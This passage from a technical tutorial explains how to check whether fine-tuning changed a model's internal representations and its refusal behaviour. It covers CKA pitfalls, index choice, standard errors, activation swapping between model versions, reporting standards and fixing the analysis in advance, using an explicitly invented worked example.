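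Comparing two untrained networks shows how much similarity the prompts and the architecture produce without learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends similar caution for interpretability in general, because probes and even causal analyses can give plausible results for random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

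A CKA close to 1 can also hide a substantial change for a mathematical reason. Usama and Chang prove that the first-order effects of a small change cancel out in CKA, which leaves only effects that grow with the square of its size. For example, suppose a layer varies equally in every direction, and fine-tuning adds independent noise whose typical length is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the activations' own. Then

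$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

A CKA of 0.97 means that the activations have moved by about 18% of their typical length ($\varepsilon \approx 0.18$). A 5% change would leave CKA at 0.998.

The developer should then recalculate CKA without the most extreme prompts, in case a few outliers dominate it, and also on a fresh set of prompts. Resampling the prompts gives an error bar. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling neurons as well when the recorded neurons stand for a larger population, but that isn't needed here because the developer has recorded the whole layer. They also prove that the squared distance counterpart of CKA, unlike CKA, has an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks as the number of inputs and neurons grows, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. But this distance is not normalised, so it also changes if fine-tuning makes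 all the activations stronger.

### Choosing a second index

A second index helps only if the suspected fault would affect it differently. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* compared seven indices on 35 image models. RSA and CKA agreed strongly, so an RSA result adds little independent evidence to a CKA result. The two indices based on canonical correlation agreed closely with each other but less with the rest.

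The study also measured how well each index separated models of different architectures or training methods. Its score, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the values:

| Index | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual neurons) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
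| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA (canonical correlation on the largest components) | 1.02 |

This ranking is useful for deciding which family a model belongs to, but it doesn't follow that RSA is the best index for detecting a change in refusals. For that purpose, the choice should depend on what may have gone wrong:

| Suspicion | Second index | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few extreme prompts dominate | Nearest-neighbour overlap | It ignores how far away the extreme prompts are |
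| A few neurons with large activations dominate | Whitened CKA | It gives every neuron the same variance first |
| The change is in small components | PWCCA or whitened CKA | Both give small components more weight |
| Fine-tuning only stretched the layer | PWCCA | It is unaffected by invertible linear maps of the second representation |

In the example, small components are the most likely cause of the disagreement. PWCCA won't work with 200 prompts, because its value is generally 1 when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. Whitened CKA is practical, but it also needs debiasing, because equalising the neurons tends to raise the effective number of dimensions.

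Ciaperoni and colleagues needed whitened CKA because a few large dimensions dominated ordinary CKA at the last layer. In three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was lowest at that layer. After whitening, the lowest value for Llama-3.1-8B was at layer 13 of 32.

Another option is to combine indices. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* found that a plain average did not help, but similarity network fusion, a method from genetics, raised $d'$ to 12.42. For each index, fusion builds a network that links every model to its nearest neighbours, then repeatedly updates each network using the others. This strengthens links that several indices support and weakens isolated ones.

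Some of that gain may come from the fusion method, which sharpens the contrast between close and distant models. Fusion also needs a collection of models, and the developer's two versions and few placebos are not enough to form a meaningful network of models. A fused score would not show which property of the representation had changed, so the study recommends keeping the individual indices for interpretation.

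### Step 3: Check the behavioural test

If we treat the two sets of 200 answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the refusal rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\cdot 0.08}{200}+\frac{0.71\cdot 0.29}{200}}\approx 0.037.$$

The fall of 0.21 is therefore about 5.6 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. However, both versions received the same requests, so the samples are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons like this one. If 50 requests went from refused to answered and eight went the other way, the paired standard error is 0.035 and the fall is 6.0 standard errors.

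Repeated wordings can matter more. Suppose the 200 prompts are 40 requests in five wordings each, and the model always treats all five wordings alike. Then there are only 40 independent observations, and the fall is 2.5 standard errors. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. A standard error that large would bring the developer's result below 1.9 standard errors.

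The scoring may also be wrong. An automatic scorer that looks for "I'm sorry" will miss refusals that are worded differently, and fine-tuning often changes a model's style. The developer should read the 58 answers that the scorer did not count as refusals. If 36 of them turn out to be refusals, the true refusal rate is 89%, only three points below the original, and the behavioural test was at fault.

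It also helps to test harmless requests. If the network used to refuse 12% of them and now refuses 3%, it may still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as before, but need a stronger signal before it refuses. Under a standard account of such decisions, in which the network refuses when a noisy signal passes a cutoff, the separation between the two kinds of request has fallen only from 2.6 to 2.4 standard deviations. The fall in refusals would be real, but mostly due to a change of cutoff, which a small change to the representation could produce.

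A finer score helps detect changes too small to reverse an answer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. The developer could compute this difference for a typical refusal and a typical compliant reply. If the score falls for nearly all requests, the change is general. If it falls for only one kind of request, the average refusal rate doesn't show where the problem is.

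Different wordings and unfamiliar requests show whether the result extends beyond the original prompts. The placebo is useful here too. Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to descriptions of urgent medical problems. The original Llama-3.1-8B then recommended urgent care more often, but a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice hardly changed its recommendations. The added words had no significant effect on a placebo fine-tuned on creative writing either, so the bad advice may not be the cause.

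Any trained part of the test, such as a probe or a model that judges the answers, needs its own control. One control for a probe is to train it on random labels, and one for a judge is to have people score a sample of the answers.

### Step 4: Swap activations between the versions

If the conflict remains, the developer can test whether the difference in activations causes the difference in refusals. Ordinary activation patching copies activations from one input to another within a single model. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the version needed here, which keeps the input fixed and copies activations from one model to the other:

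1. Give both versions the same request and record the original's activations after layer $\ell$.
2. Put these activations into the fine-tuned version at the same point, for every token.
3. Let the fine-tuned version's remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Repeat at each step of the answer, running both versions on the same text so far.
5. Repeat for other layers and in the other direction.

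The procedure resembles stitching, but it needs no joining layer. The two versions started from the same weights, so their neurons usually still correspond. Leaving out the layer also removes the risk that it learns the task during training.

If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the refusal rates of the original and fine-tuned versions, and $R_\ell$ is the rate after swapping the original's activations in at layer $\ell$, the share of the fall that the swap reverses is

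$$\frac{R_\ell-R_B}{R_A-R_B}.$$

These are invented results:

| Swap after layer | Original's activations in the fine-tuned version | Fine-tuned activations in the original |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 71% | 92% |
| 8 | 72% | 91% |
| 16 | 74% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 76% |
| 24 | 90% | 73% |
| 32 | 92% | 71% |

The last row is uninformative if fine-tuning did not change the output layer, because replacing everything before it recreates the other model. The main finding is the large jump between layers 16 and 20. At layer 20, the swap reverses 81% of the fall, so the activations there must differ in a way that affects refusals. The CKA of 0.97 at the same layer does not reveal this difference, probably because the difference is small compared with everything else the layer represents.

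If refusals instead stayed near 71% until the swap reached layer 30, the change would lie in the last layers, and the CKA result showing layer 20 almost unaffected would be correct. If a swap after layer 4 restored the 92% refusal rate, the important change would be in the first four layers.

Testing both directions can also reveal changes that work only together. Suppose the base model refuses 92% of requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 71%. If the base model's early layers with the fine-tuned late layers still refuse 92%, and so does the reverse combination, neither half alone causes the fall. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) measures this kind of dependence by comparing the effect of the same late layers after the base model's early layers and after the fine-tuned model's. In this example, those effects are 0 and −21 percentage points.

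Real results are rarely as clear-cut as the table. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes swapping activations at 12 layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of two language models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. The inputs were summaries from textbooks, and the score under study differed between versions. Swapping the activations computed on the summaries themselves transferred none of the difference in OLMo 2. In Apertus, it transferred 22–46% in one direction at layers 2 to 12, and nothing from layer 14 onwards.

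Swapping the layer 12 activations of the tokens after the text lowered the base version of Apertus from 0.43 to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned version's own score of −0.04. A mixture of two models can therefore behave in a way that neither does, so a large effect does not necessarily mean that the swap transferred behaviour from one model to the other.

The developer should also swap in activations from a placebo, and from the original's response to an unrelated request. If these swaps restore refusals too, swapping is disturbing the model in a general way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a patch can succeed without identifying a unique cause, and can fail even when the patched activations are relevant. If the swaps are inconclusive, the developer can get separate evidence by briefly retraining the model on refusals and comparing how quickly it learns with a suitable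 reference, as in the unlearning studies.

### Step 5: If both results survive, report both and narrow the claim

In the invented example, both measurements are correct. A claim that fits the evidence would be: "On these 200 requests, the overall geometry of layer 20 is about as close to the original as after a harmless fine-tune. Refusals fell by 21 points, and restoring the original activations at that layer reverses about four fifths of the fall." The broader claims that fine-tuning "barely changed the model" or "reorganised the model" are both false.

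Ciaperoni and colleagues propose reporting standards for this kind of comparison. They argue that explaining two versions of a model separately does not explain why its behaviour changed, and they set out ten requirements in four groups:

| Group | What a report should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both versions in the same way, locate the change, and link it to the change in behaviour |
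| Validity | Repeat the analysis with other wordings and seeds, and use a placebo |
| Actionability | Test the explanation by intervening, and identify something developers can adjust |
| Monitoring | Find when in training the change began, link claims to data and code, and separate correlation from causation |

The researchers applied the standards to a small Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. On 93 urgent cases, the model recommended urgent care 10.8% of the time, down from 29.0% before fine-tuning. A placebo model trained on good medical advice showed no significant change. CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was lowest at the third-to-last layer, and the pattern across layers barely changed with new wordings or seeds (a correlation of 0.99).

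Their report nevertheless labels the CKA finding "Correlational", because CKA shows where the representations differ but not whether the difference affects the advice. The evidence for the causal claim is a swap at that layer, which raised urgent-care recommendations to 22.6%, reversing about 65% of the fall. The reverse swap lowered the original model's rate to 10.8%.

The choice of behavioural score made a difference even here. When a language model rated the answers for safety, the original scored 3.57 out of 5, the fine-tuned version 1.97 and the swapped version 3.73, which looks like a full recovery. The control is also weaker than it seems. Swapping the third layer had no significant benefit, but most of the fine-tuned layers come after it. Comparing the chosen layer with the layers next to it would better show whether it is special.

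These standards are one research group's proposal. Meeting them doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, but it makes it easier to see which claims have causal support. The example report also lists as an open question when the harmful behaviour began, because its writers did not analyse intermediate versions from the fine-tuning.

### What the checks cost

| Check | Extra work in the example |
|---|---|
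| Same inputs, layer and version | Reading the code and rerunning 200 prompts |
| Debiasing, shuffling, removing outliers, whitened CKA | Calculations on saved activations |
| Untrained baseline or fresh prompts | One more pass through each model |
| Different seed or placebo | A full fine-tuning run for each copy |
| Better behavioural test | New answers, and people to read some of them |
| Swaps after all 32 layers, both directions | 12,800 new answers |

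If the developer first swapped only after every fourth layer, the last figure would fall to 3,200, and they could then examine the layers around any jump. For comparison, Usama and Chang's study of system prompts in 17 models took about 79 GPU-hours, including the probes and interventions. That is less than five hours per model on average, although the largest models needed more powerful hardware. Statistical checks on the behavioural results take almost no computing time. For a large model, placebo runs will probably take the most, so it makes sense to do the less demanding checks first.

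### Fixing the analysis in advance

With so many possible checks, a developer who wants to release the model could keep trying indices and layers until one combination shows no change, and a critic could keep going until one shows a large change. Four indices and five layers give 20 comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Results from related indices and neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

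Researchers can change how they choose a layer after seeing the results without any bad intent. For their larger models, Ciaperoni and colleagues switched to whitened CKA after ordinary CKA had pointed to the last layer. In Qwen3-4B, whitened CKA pointed to layer 15, but swaps there produced garbled answers, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B, whitened CKA also pointed to the last layer, so they used the third-to-last. They disclose each decision and give a sensible reason for it, but they used a different rule for each of the three models. Their results would be stronger evidence that CKA can find the right layer if one rule, chosen beforehand, had worked for all three.

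The developer can avoid this problem by writing down the analysis plan before looking at the results. In the invented example, the developer would specify the prompts, layer, token position, index, refusal score and controls, and what each result would mean. For instance, CKA would count as having detected a change only if it fell below the lowest value among the placebos. If the developer needs to explore first, they can use half of the requests to choose a layer and the other half to test the choice.

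The plan should also specify how small a difference must be to count as no change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such limits in advance, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose the developer counts the refusal rate as unchanged if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within five percentage points of zero. With 200 independent answers from each version and a refusal rate of 92% in both, the interval would extend 5.3 points either side of zero, so the test would miss the standard even though the two rates were identical. With 600 answers from each, it would extend about three points. The developer can calculate this before running the model.

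Unplanned checks are still worth doing, because researchers may discover an outlier or a broken scorer only afterwards. The report should list every check, including those with unwelcome results, and mark which were added later.
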